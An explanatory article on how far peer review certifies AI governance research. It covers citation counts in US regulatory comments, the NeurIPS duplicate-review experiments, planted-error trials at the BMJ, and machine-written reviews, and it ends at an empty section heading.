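# Peer review and unrefereed research in AI governance: what counts as evidence in policy debate

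## What is AI governance research, and what does peer review certify?

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and of the risks those arrangements address. In peer review, or refereeing, independent specialists assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. Lawyers, political scientists, economists and computer scientists publish on AI governance in refereed journals and conference proceedings. They also write white papers, which an institute, company, campaign group or government issues under its own name; preprints, which authors post before or without refereeing; and blog posts. Grey literature is work that appears outside journals, books and refereed proceedings, and policymakers use it alongside refereed work.

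### The field and its producers

The usual definition of "AI governance" is both descriptive and normative. In a book chapter, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) uses the term to describe the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and to express the hope that these will promote effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive decisions. The definition covers company practice and professional norms as much as acts of government. It had changed very little since appearing in less formal places. The slides for a talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), used almost the same words, without "safe", and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI governance* (Dafoe, 2020), covered similar ground.

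Questions in AI governance research range from the technical to the openly political. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts the work by purpose. Some of it clarifies the problem by asking how the technology may develop, who will build it and what could go wrong. Some identifies options by asking which companies, chip suppliers, states and standards bodies could influence the outcome, and how. The rest recommends policy. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda that draws on political science, separates empirical questions (where AI is coming under global rules, and why those rules take the form they do) from normative ones (what ideals the rules should meet). It characterises existing scholarship as mainly descriptive or policy-oriented.

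Any count of AI governance research depends on how the field is defined. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, define it as technical and applied work on safety and reliability, so an engineering paper on making a language model more dependable qualifies. They found 1,178 such papers from January 2020 to March 2025, 795 from six American universities and 383 from five AI companies. Across generative AI research as a whole, with credit for each paper split among its authors' institutions, the companies had fewer papers than the universities (1,527 against 3,578) but more citations (119,845 against 78,858). OpenAlex, the open database of scholarly works they relied on, held no papers from Anthropic, one of the five companies, so they collected its research from its website. At least one of the indexes that researchers use to find papers therefore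 misses an influential part of the literature.

Their sample leaves out think tanks, governments and campaigners, whose output matters a good deal to policy. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a Stanford compilation, counted American AI policy papers from 27 think tanks, policy institutes and university centres, including Brookings, RAND, the Heritage Foundation and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and from six consultancies and companies, including McKinsey and Google AI. Among government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute tests models and publishes results, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology writes guidance on evaluating them. Some organisations combine research with campaigning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for halting the race to superhuman AI, has a Technical Governance Team,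 whose *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) catalogues about 400 research questions.

Outsiders cannot read some AI governance research at all. *Advanced AI Governance* covers refereed articles, reports, books and web forums, but estimates that it includes at most 70% of the research, partly because much of the important work is unpublished.

### Why a field cannot be peer-reviewed

*Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), gives a standard definition of peer review as the critical examination of papers submitted to a journal by experts, most of them from outside its staff. Peer review therefore applies to individual papers, not to AI governance research as a whole. "The peer-reviewed evidence on AI risk" can only mean a collection of separate papers that each passed review, at different venues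 and under different rules, and somebody has to choose which papers to include.

Referees of a literature review judge the review itself, so a blog post it cites remains unrefereed. Their approval also applies to only one version of the text. If the authors later post a revised preprint with a new estimate, the referees have not reviewed that estimate.

### One paper's route

Suppose two researchers send a journal their study of how companies report AI incidents. An editor first decides whether to send it to outside reviewers. At *Nature Cancer*, according to the editorial *From the editor's desk*, the chief editor passes each manuscript to the editor responsible for its subject, who reads it in detail and usually discusses it with at least one colleague. They consider how far it advances on the published literature and whether the dataset is sufficiently developed. Many papers are rejected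 at this stage. *Nature* is an extreme case. According to its figures, as relayed by Manusights, a commercial site for authors, its editors take a median of eight days to make this first decision, decline most manuscripts without review and accept about 8%.

If the study passes this stage, the editor looks for referees. *Reviewer Roles and Responsibilities*, guidance from the Council of Science Editors, describes editors searching, often with a database, for people whose expertise closely matches the topic and whom the journal has not already overburdened. Typically, two or three referees read the manuscript and write reports. According to the publisher BMC's guide *Editorial process after submission*, they assess whether the methods, analysis and interpretation are technically sound and scientifically valid. The editor then accepts the paper as it is, asks for minor or major revisions, or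 rejects it. Authors who revise normally answer the reports point by point, and the editor may send the new version back to the same referees. At *Nature*, the median time from submission to acceptance, including revisions, is 321 days.

The editor decides whether to publish a paper. Under the ICMJE rules, a peer-reviewed journal does not have to send a manuscript to referees or follow their advice, and the editor may decide for reasons unrelated to quality, such as whether the paper suits the journal. Rejection is therefore weak evidence that a study is wrong. Acceptance means that an editor chose to publish the study, usually after reading a few specialists' opinions.

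Machine-learning research mostly goes through conferences, which work to a fixed timetable. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest, describes its process in guidelines for a track that takes dataset papers. Referees bid for the submissions they want to read, write reviews, read the authors' replies and discuss the paper. "Area chairs", who oversee the referees, then decide with more senior chairs whether to accept the paper. The conference publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the referees' names. Medical editors following the ICMJE rules keep reports confidential unless both referee and author agree to release them. A legislator's adviser can therefore read the referees' criticisms of an accepted NeurIPS paper, which is seldom possible for a journal article.

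Some journals that advertise peer review do not carry it out. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) warns of "predatory" journals that accept almost everything, charge authors a fee and choose names that resemble those of established journals.

### What referees check, and what they rarely do

Glonti, Cauchi and colleagues (2019), in *A scoping review on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers*, searched 209 articles and 13 pieces of grey literature for statements of what referees at biomedical journals should do. They condensed these into 73 tasks, 36 of which concern the content of particular sections of a manuscript. Of the statements about referees' roles, 87 call for constructive criticism and 84 for improving the manuscript, while only 11 ask referees to weed out scientifically invalid work. These are expectations rather than observed practice, and they come from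 medicine, but other venues give similar instructions. CSE asks referees to check that the methods are detailed enough for a reader to judge and replicate the study, and that the authors cite the relevant work. NeurIPS (2026) lists quality, clarity, significance and originality in its general guidelines; under quality, referees consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses.

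Referees can do all of that from the text, which is mostly what they work from. NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line of a proof. Its dataset track does not require them to read the supplementary material, which in AI papers often contains the prompts, full results and details of data collection.

Few referees take the further step of rerunning the code. For *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2025) surveyed 452 professors in India and the United States. One, an engineer, noted that leading machine-learning conferences now encourage authors to submit code, but admitted being unwilling to run it because of time pressure. Most of the referees interviewed for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* did not ask for code or data unless the conference required authors to share them.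 Venues often don't require this. Of 275 ecology and evolution journals in *From policy to practice*, 22.6% required authors to share data during peer review and 20.7% required them to share code. Even then, access to the files doesn't guarantee that referees check them. Another professor in the survey by Chakravorti and colleagues asked for the raw data behind an article in a good journal, analysed them and concluded that they were fake.

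The obstacle is mainly labour. In *CODECHECK*, Nüst and Eglen (2021) propose that journals appoint a separate person to run the authors' code, and they report 25 such checks. Excluding the time the code took to run, a check generally took two to five hours, about as long as an ordinary review. The checker only *verifies* that the code produces the published output. Someone else must still judge whether the code implements the right method for the question (*validation*).

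Some journals also check a paper's data or code. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* cites the *American Journal of Political Science* and *Ecology Letters* as examples of independent checks on both. Referees for *Scientific Data* use eight questions to evaluate the dataset itself, according to its 2016 editorial *Let referees see the data*. Some medical editors want an independent biostatistician to analyse trial data before they accept a study. The term "peer-reviewed" applies to these journals and to those where nobody examines the data or code. How reliably referees catch errors in either case is "widely debated", in ICMJE's phrase.

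### Between refereed and unrefereed

Much AI governance research is published in forms that receive some checking, though not the kind described above. The table shows how eight of these forms are usually checked, but individual outlets differ. A system card is a developer's own report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model it releases.

| Form | Who checks it before publication | Are the checks public? |
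|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper | Organisers and volunteer referees, who accept work in progress | Depends on the workshop |
| Reviewed blog track | Referees whom the track's organisers recruit | Depends on the track |
| Journal policy forum | Staff editors, with outside referees at their discretion | Rarely |
| Student-edited US law review | Law students, who select articles and check footnotes; some consult faculty | No |
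| Economics working paper | Often nobody, beyond rules on who may post in the series | No |
| Think-tank report with internal review | Colleagues, and sometimes outside readers whom the think tank picks | Rarely, though the acknowledgements may name the readers |
| System card | The developer's staff, with outside testers for some sections | In part: the developer chooses what to print, but some testers publish their own reports |
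| Forum post | Nobody, apart from moderators who enforce site rules | No prior checks; readers' later comments are public |

Review that is strong on expertise, thoroughness or openness can be weak on the others. Law students editing a journal may check every footnote, which few referees would do, but they are not specialists in the subject. A forum post can attract sharp public criticism from people who know the field well, or none, because nobody has a duty to read it. Workshop papers call for particular caution because they carry the name of a well-known conference. NeurIPS says that, in contrast to its main programme, workshop ideas "may be only partially supported or in progress".

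### Five kinds of claim

What a referee can establish also depends on what the authors assert, and one paper may assert several different sorts of thing.

The first kind of research is **measurement**. Strauss and colleagues report that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords and used an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to help identify and classify the safety papers. A referee can question the keywords, ask whether six American universities represent academia, and ask how often people checked the model's classifications, but someone would have to repeat the search to find out whether the 4% figure is right.

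A **forecast** is about something that has not happened yet. The catalogue of forecasting methods in *Advanced AI Governance* includes an argument, based on real interest rates, that financial markets do not expect advanced AI soon. If investors foresaw an economic explosion, the argument goes, they would save less and borrow more, which would push rates up. Referees cannot certify that a forecast will come true, but they can examine the economic model, the data and the assumption that markets are efficient. They can also insist that the authors state their uncertainty and give a date by which events would prove them wrong.

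**Legal analysis** is easier to check in one respect, because the evidence is usually public. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, compares European, American and Chinese rules with what is technically feasible. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and requires the provider of such a model to notify the European Commission. Reuel and colleagues object that regulators had no method of verifying whether someone was training a large model. A referee can check their reading against the Act, although a conference of computer scientists is more likely to catch a technical error than a legal one. The law can also change after a paper is accepted. *Position* also analyses President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which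 President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The strength of a **conceptual argument** depends on its distinctions and inferences. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which appeared in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, distinguishes "substantive" regulation, such as bans on food ingredients, from "process" regulation, such as compulsory nutrition labels. It argues that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban but counts in favour of rules that would bring more information to light. Referees can test whether the distinction is clear, whether the conclusion follows and whether the paper meets the obvious objections. They could all recommend publication even if they rejected the conclusion.

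A **policy proposal** adds a judgement about what is worth doing. Based on their counts, Strauss and colleagues recommend that outside researchers get structured access to data on AI systems in use, probably with legal protection for companies that disclose it. Referees can assess whether the findings support the recommendation, whether it is workable, and whether the paper considers the costs and the alternatives. But they have no more authority than any other citizen on the political question of whether the public knowledge gained would justify the burden on companies and the risk to users' privacy.

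## How much of the research cited in AI policy has been peer reviewed?

About one in ten of the sources that people cite to American regulators on AI is a refereed research article. This estimate is based on counts in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, for which Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the citations in written comments to federal agencies. Most of the sources they collected were not research articles. Among the research articles whose status they could establish, 58% had passed peer review and 42% were preprints. The study is itself a preprint, and some of its statements do not match its tables.

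### Counting the citations in public comments

American agencies usually make a rule by publishing a draft, inviting comments and considering them before issuing the final version. They also ask for information before deciding whether to act. In both cases, the public file is called a docket. Tran and colleagues searched the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, for AI terms and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

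The search returned 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after filtering. The largest group they removed was 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also dropped near-identical letters from mass campaigns, and they ignored research papers that commenters had merely attached. The result describes fairly long, individually written submissions, which are the ones most likely to cite research. (The number of dockets is less certain than it looks: one of the regression tables covers all 2,664 comments but lists only 26 dockets.)

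The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They tested it on 101 documents that they had annotated by hand. Depending on the citation format, 80% to 82% of the citations it extracted matched their annotations, and it found 81% to 90% of the citations they had marked. Errors of that size affect the total number of citations more than the percentage from each type of source, unless the model missed some types more often than others. The test doesn't show whether it did, because it measured accuracy by citation format rather than type of source.

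Simple rules then sorted most of the citations. For example, a link to arxiv.org indicated a research article, and a .gov address indicated a government document. A second model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web and identified the sources that the rules could not classify. The researchers checked 623 of its classifications and found three mistakes.

The researchers recorded each article's status on the day the comment was submitted, so a paper that a journal published a month later counts as a preprint. This is the right test of what a regulator could rely on at the time, but it slightly overstates the unrefereed share because some of those preprints had already been approved by referees and were awaiting publication. In a hand check of 180 papers, the recorded status was correct for 169.

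### Most cited sources are not research articles

| Type of source | Citations | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 14,403 | 54.3% |
| Research articles | 5,364 | 20.2% |
| Government documents | 5,095 | 19.2% |
| Legal sources | 1,678 | 6.3% |
| All | 26,540 | 100% |

The researchers could determine whether the cited article was refereed or a preprint for 4,451 of the 5,364 citations to research articles. Of these, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints and 2,584 were to refereed articles. Citations to refereed articles made up 9.7% of all citations in the comments, or 13.2% counting every article of unknown status as refereed.

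The remaining 87% to 90% is not necessarily weak evidence. Statutes and court rulings don't go through peer review, and an agency's own statistics may be the best source on the point at issue. Websites are harder to assess because, as Tran and colleagues note, they can hold anything from technical reports to company blog posts. News articles account for 3,497 of the website citations, pages on university domains for 914 and social media for 276. Tran and colleagues could not break down the other 9,716. A think tank's white paper or a developer's system card would often be counted as a website, although many readers would call it research.

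The 41.9% figure therefore probably underestimates how much of the cited research is unrefereed. If a quarter of the 9,716 unclassified web pages were research reports, unrefereed research would outnumber refereed research by about 4,300 citations to 2,600, and the refereed share would fall from 58% to 38%. The true proportion is unknown, but the example shows how much the answer depends on whether grey literature is counted.

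The 1,867 citations went to 921 different preprints, 401 of which (43.5%) had since appeared in a refereed venue. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier estimate for computer science that was as high as 66%, and suggest that the gap is probably due to many of the preprints being recent. The other 520 may be awaiting a decision, may have been rejected, or may never have been submitted to a journal. Whether the 401 are sounder than the 520 depends on how well referees pick out good work.

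### Who cites preprints, and who cites their own work

Among the six types of commenter, preprints made up the smallest share of the research articles cited by trade associations and coalitions (26.4%) and the largest share of those cited by civil society organisations (51.0%). This difference may reflect the habits of a few organisations that comment often. When Tran and colleagues allowed for this and for the length of comments, they found no statistically significant difference between any two types.

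The table compares the organisational commenters. The first two columns of figures are adjusted for length, with businesses set at 1 and 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns are raw counts and cover only research articles.

| Commenter | Citations per comment | Odds that a cited article is a preprint | Articles from the commenter's own organisation | Preprints among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
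| Business | 1 | 1 | 117 of 748 (15.6%) | 75 (64.1%) |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 0.67 (0.40–1.11) | 7 of 443 (1.6%) | 2 (28.6%) |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 1.22 (0.79–1.89) | 179 of 1,302 (13.7%) | 87 (48.6%) |
| University | 2.40 | 0.68 (0.42–1.11) | 462 of 1,146 (40.3%) | 178 (38.5%) |
| Government body | 2.15 | 0.47 (0.21–1.07) | 27 of 173 (15.6%) | 5 (18.5%) |

The intervals are wide. For instance, the odds that a government body cites a preprint could be anywhere from about a fifth of a business's odds to slightly above them. The data are compatible with no difference between the groups, but also with fairly big differences.

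The evidence is clearer that businesses cite less than universities and civil society organisations, which included more than twice as many citations in comments of the same length. This counts against the theory of information capture, in which companies win over regulators by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. At least in these dockets, businesses did not submit more of it. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at about three times the rate that businesses did, and government documents at about twice the rate.

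Self-citation is common in every group. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once, counting websites as well as research. Just 38 commenters produced more than half of the self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). Thirteen of them were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. An agency may want to hear from an organisation because of its research, so self-citation is not necessarily a fault. But a regulator who reads several such comments may see a narrower body of evidence than the number of citations suggests.

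Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that, for research articles, businesses most often refer to their own work, but their table shows the opposite, with universities at 40.3% and businesses at 15.6%. The numbers support the narrower finding that when businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of it was unrefereed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations. Its published interval of 55% to 72% matches what a standard formula gives for 117 independent observations, but a few companies could have supplied most of the citations. Tran and colleagues present the pattern as something for others to investigate, which seems appropriate.

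They also did not record whether a comment supported or opposed regulation, so they could not test whether one side relied more on unrefereed work. An older study of comments on tobacco rules, which they cite, found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters on sources that were unrefereed or had conflicts of interest.

### What rose from 5% to 40%

Tran and colleagues point out that their 41.9% is close to a figure from Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne, who reported in 2025 that preprint citation in AI policy had risen from about 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. That rise is more likely to be a trend in academic articles, though Tran and colleagues describe it as one in AI policy documents.

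Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications, shows nearly the same rise over the same years and regions. In 2015 it held 241 publications from the United States, Europe and South Korea that matched the keywords "AI" and "policy", and nine of them (3.7%) cited at least one arXiv preprint. In 2024, 1,338 of 3,478 did (38.5%). These totals add the three regions together, so an article with authors in two of them may count twice. Barring indexing errors, none of the publications is an official policy document.

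The two percentages also have different denominators. The Web of Science figure is the share of *articles* that cite arXiv at least once, whereas the figure for public comments is the share of *citations* that went to preprints. If every article had 60 references and exactly one was to arXiv, the first measure would be 100% and the second less than 2%. Both figures are near 40% by coincidence, and the similarity does not show that regulators and academics rely on preprints to the same degree.

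Nor was the rise steady. The share peaked in all three regions in 2023 and fell in 2024:

| Region | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8% | 43.6% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Europe | 4.8% | 31.3% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
| South Korea | 0% | 41.3% | 44.9% | 42.2% |

The South Korean figure for 2015 is based on only nine publications. The keywords are also imprecise. In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, so a search for "AI" and "policy" can pick up engineering papers unrelated to government.

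Scholars writing on AI policy seem to use preprints more than academics in general. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, linked six large preprint servers to a bibliographic database and looked at citations from long-established journals. Nearly one article in five cited a preprint in 2021, the peak year. In the Web of Science data for AI and policy, the share that year was 38%, counting only arXiv preprints. Miura and Sakata also found that a growing share of preprint citations went to papers that no journal had later published. The increase was larger than they would expect from the growing supply of preprints or from a few very popular ones.

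### Citations in policy documents

To study what officials and their advisers cite, researchers often use Overton, a database launched in 2019 that indexes documents from governments, think tanks and international organisations. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 17.5 million documents, on all subjects, that Overton held in June 2025. Only 7.7% cited scholarly work that Overton could identify, and 10.6% cited another policy document.

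Scholarly citations are concentrated in a minority of documents. Documents with any scholarly references averaged about 18 each, and one had 14,633. Governments issued 85.7% of the documents in the database, international organisations 8.0% and think tanks 6.0%, so the overall average mostly reflects government publications.

Only a small share of research papers are cited in policy documents. Murat and colleagues cite a study of 12.3 million papers published between 2012 and 2018, of which about 1.1% had been cited at least once in the policy documents tracked by Altmetric, another database. In an earlier study of papers from 2000 to 2014, the share was 0.32%.

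The 7.7% is not directly comparable with the results for AI comments, because it is a share of documents and covers every field of policy. Overton also searches only for references to scholarly works and other policy documents, so it would miss most of the news articles and web pages cited so often in the AI comments. In this study, a "scholarly" reference is a work with a digital identifier that appears in at least one of four academic databases. It need not be refereed, since one of those databases, OpenAlex, also lists preprints.

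Even when policymakers cite refereed research, they may not cite the same research. A 2025 study in *Science* by Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang, as summarised by Tran and colleagues, found that American congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties drew on largely separate literatures. Only 5% of the papers they cited were cited by both sides. The study was not about AI, but it suggests that a rule favouring refereed sources would have limited effect, since two opposing reports could both follow it and share almost no sources.

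### Citation and influence

A citation shows that an author put a source in a document, but not that anyone in government read the source, believed it or changed a decision because of it. Tran and colleagues did not analyse what each citation was for, so a paper that a commenter quoted to attack it counts the same as one that supplied the main argument. They also could not measure the effect on regulation, because many of the dockets have not yet led to any.

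Research on other American rules suggests that the link between comments and outcomes is weak. Alexander Love, whose 2026 study Tran and colleagues discuss, analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, and Love argues that they did this to build a record that would stand up in court. But a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, so evidence may have some influence that citations don't show.

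Research can influence policy without being cited. A company that includes few references in its written comment may make its case through lobbying, the press or testimony to Congress, and Tran and colleagues warn that industry has a large advantage over other groups in all three. An official may also take an idea from a preprint but cite a later government report that repeats it. A count like theirs would include the report but not the preprint.

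### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

The preprints available to cite depend partly on what preprint servers accept, and arXiv, the most important server for AI, has become more selective. In October 2025, it announced that its computer-science section would take review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had accepted them. Moderators had previously admitted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. arXiv's stated reason, which HKUST Library quotes, was that language models had made papers quick and easy to produce, particularly those without new research results.

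The rule did not apply to ordinary research papers. arXiv's announcement specifically said that scientific studies of how technology affects society could still be posted before peer review, so an experiment on how officials use AI advice, or a new dataset of AI incidents, could still appear as a preprint. A survey of proposals for licensing AI developers, or an essay in favour of one of them, first had to be accepted by a journal or a full conference. arXiv did not accept review at a conference workshop as sufficient.

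Governance research contains a lot of surveys and essays, so it is more exposed to the rule than most of computer science. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much more. Its authors used a classifier to predict which of about 138,000 arXiv computer-science papers were reviews, and a detector called Pangram to estimate how many contained machine-generated text:

| Topic | Predicted to be reviews | Predicted to contain generated text |
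|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 59.7% | 15.9% |
| Health informatics | 45.5% | 23.6% |
| Sociology and political science | 33.2% | 11.3% |
| Ocean engineering | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| Computational mechanics | 2.6% | 7.9% |

The topic labels come from OpenAlex, whose "safety research" label does not necessarily mean AI safety. Sociology and political science probably matches governance work more closely. By these estimates, papers in that field were seven times as likely to be reviews as papers in ocean engineering, but only slightly more likely to contain generated text. If the estimates are right, a rule meant to reduce machine-written papers falls heavily on the field because more of its papers are reviews, even though it produces few more machine-written papers than ocean engineering does.

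The rule does not force anyone to go through peer review, because an institute can post a literature review on its own website instead, where legislators and journalists can read it just as easily. That would complicate future counts, since Tran and colleagues treated a link to arXiv as a sign of a research article, while a report on an institute's site would often count as a website. If authors move their surveys from arXiv to institute sites, the measured share of preprints will fall even though regulators are reading the same unrefereed papers. The surveys that remain on arXiv will have passed review, but a count based on publication date will record some as preprints until the journal or conference version comes out.

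## How well does peer review separate sound papers from unsound ones?

Acceptance by a journal or conference is weak evidence that a paper is sound. In experiments at a medical journal, referees missed on average about seven in ten of the serious errors researchers had planted in a manuscript. When two committees at a leading AI conference judged the same submissions, each rejected about half the papers the other accepted. The committees' choices were still better than random, and the medical journal's referees who recommended rejection had noticed more errors than those who did not.

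How much the label "peer reviewed" should raise a reader's confidence depends on how often venues accept sound papers and how often they accept unsound ones. Both rates are hard to measure because researchers would need to know, independently of peer review, which papers are sound.

### Planted errors

One way to test whether referees catch flaws is to put errors into a paper on purpose. Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential referees. Among the 221 who responded, the median referee found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial by the journal's then editor, reported the main results before Godlee and her colleagues published the trial in 1998.

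A larger trial at the same journal produced similar results. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested whether a workshop or a self-taught course would improve referees' work. Their 2008 paper, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported which errors the referees caught. The researchers randomly assigned 607 referees to one of the two forms of training or to none, and sent them all the same three papers during the study. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each one, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later commentary on peer review. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

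A paper's two or three referees may catch different errors. If each of three referees had a 29% chance of spotting any given major error, at least one would spot it 64% of the time, and together they would find nearly six of the nine errors. This estimate is optimistic because some errors are harder to see than others, so all three referees would tend to miss the same ones.

An editor can reject a paper without a complete list of its errors, and the referees' recommendations were somewhat related to the errors they found. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how patients are assigned to treatments. More than 60% of the referees who recommended rejection had identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Neither trial included an unaltered paper for comparison, so they measured how often referees miss errors but not how often they reject sound work.

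Training made little difference to how many errors referees caught. Cochrane's 2023 systematic review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, found only one trial that measured this. Trained referees caught an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained referees 2.7, and Cochrane rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Adding a referee with statistical expertise may help more. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, an earlier systematic review, found two trials in which this improved the final manuscript, but both took place at the same journal.

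These experiments come from medicine, which has settled standards for judging a clinical trial. The detection rate could well be lower for AI governance papers, which often span several disciplines, but experiments in medicine can't establish that.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, ran a different kind of test in 2014 and again in 2021. Its organisers picked about 10% of submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs, analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

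| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

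The 23% and the 51% describe the same 203 papers, though people sometimes quote the first to show that peer review is fairly consistent and the second to show that it is a lottery. The committees agreed about most submissions because they rejected most of them. Agreement was much rarer among the papers that at least one committee accepted. If the committees had chosen at random, each would have rejected about 77% of the other's choices, so 51% is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

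Committee members who later compared the two sets of reviews for disputed papers said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. The organisers accepted a disputed paper unless the committee that rejected it had found a fatal flaw. They rejected only four papers for that reason, so most of the disagreement was probably about merit rather than outright error.

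Selection for higher honours was no more reliable. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for the conference's most prominent presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. Policymakers therefore have little reason to treat such a distinction as extra proof that a paper is sound.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to work out where the disagreement came from. They modelled the score that a referee gives a paper as the sum of three parts:

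score = *f* + *b* + *ε*

Here *f* is the quality on which referees agree, *b* is a referee's general leniency or harshness, and *ε* is that referee's personal opinion of the paper. Across roughly 6,000 scores, the variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correction for leniency, about half of the remaining variation (1.28 out of 2.55) reflects shared judgement and half individual opinion. This implies a correlation of 0.50 between two committees' scores, close to the 0.55 observed in the experiment.

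The NeurIPS experiments measured how often two committees agreed, not whether the papers they accepted were sound. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Committees could also disagree often while rejecting every unsound paper. Suppose half of 1,000 submissions are unsound, and two committees each reject all of those and accept a random 45% of the sound ones. They would disagree about 25% of the submissions, and each would reject 55% of the papers that the other accepted, which is close to what NeurIPS observed. The results are therefore consistent with peer review being excellent at filtering out errors, useless at it, or anything in between.

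Cortes and Lawrence also examined how often the 2014 papers were cited over the next seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the referees' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was weak (0.22). They concluded that the referees were better at recognising poor papers than good ones, although the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations measure influence rather than soundness, but the finding fits the *BMJ* trials, in which referees noticed some serious faults and missed many others.

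### More submissions and machine-written reviews

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 9,122 in 2021. Many researchers complained that this growth had made reviewing more arbitrary, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that it had. In 2025 the main track received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290. arXiv's new rule on surveys and position papers gives researchers who write them another reason to submit. The 2021 experiment also predates ChatGPT, so its favorable comparison with 2014 may no longer hold.

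Some referees now use language models to write their reviews. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. Their method compares word frequencies in a large set of reviews with those typical of human and machine writing. It gives an estimate for the whole set but does not identify individual machine-written reviews.

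In a later analysis, Pangram, whose detector was used to estimate generated text on arXiv, individually classified about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another of the largest machine-learning conferences. It classified 21% of them as entirely machine-generated, according to a November 2025 news report in *Nature*. Pangram sells detection software, so it benefits from interest in the problem. A detector also assesses only who wrote the words, not whether the judgement is right. A referee may have read the paper closely and asked a model to turn rough notes into prose, or may have uploaded the paper without reading it and submitted the model's opinion as an expert review.

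Language models can also improve reviews. At ICLR 2025, organisers randomly selected reviews to receive automated feedback on vague or mistaken comments, and 27% of the referees who received it revised their reviews. This suggests that those referees put in more effort, but it doesn't show that they caught more errors in the papers.

Invented references are easier to verify than machine-written prose. In January 2026 GPTZero, another company that sells detection software, reported at least 100 of them in about 50 (1%) of the 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers it had scanned. Its software flagged references that it could not match to anything online, and people then checked them. NeurIPS responded, correctly, that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. But anyone can expose an invented reference by searching for its title. Several referees and an area chair approved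 each of these papers, which suggests that they don't routinely check references, and a policy adviser shouldn't assume that they have.

### Preprints and their published versions

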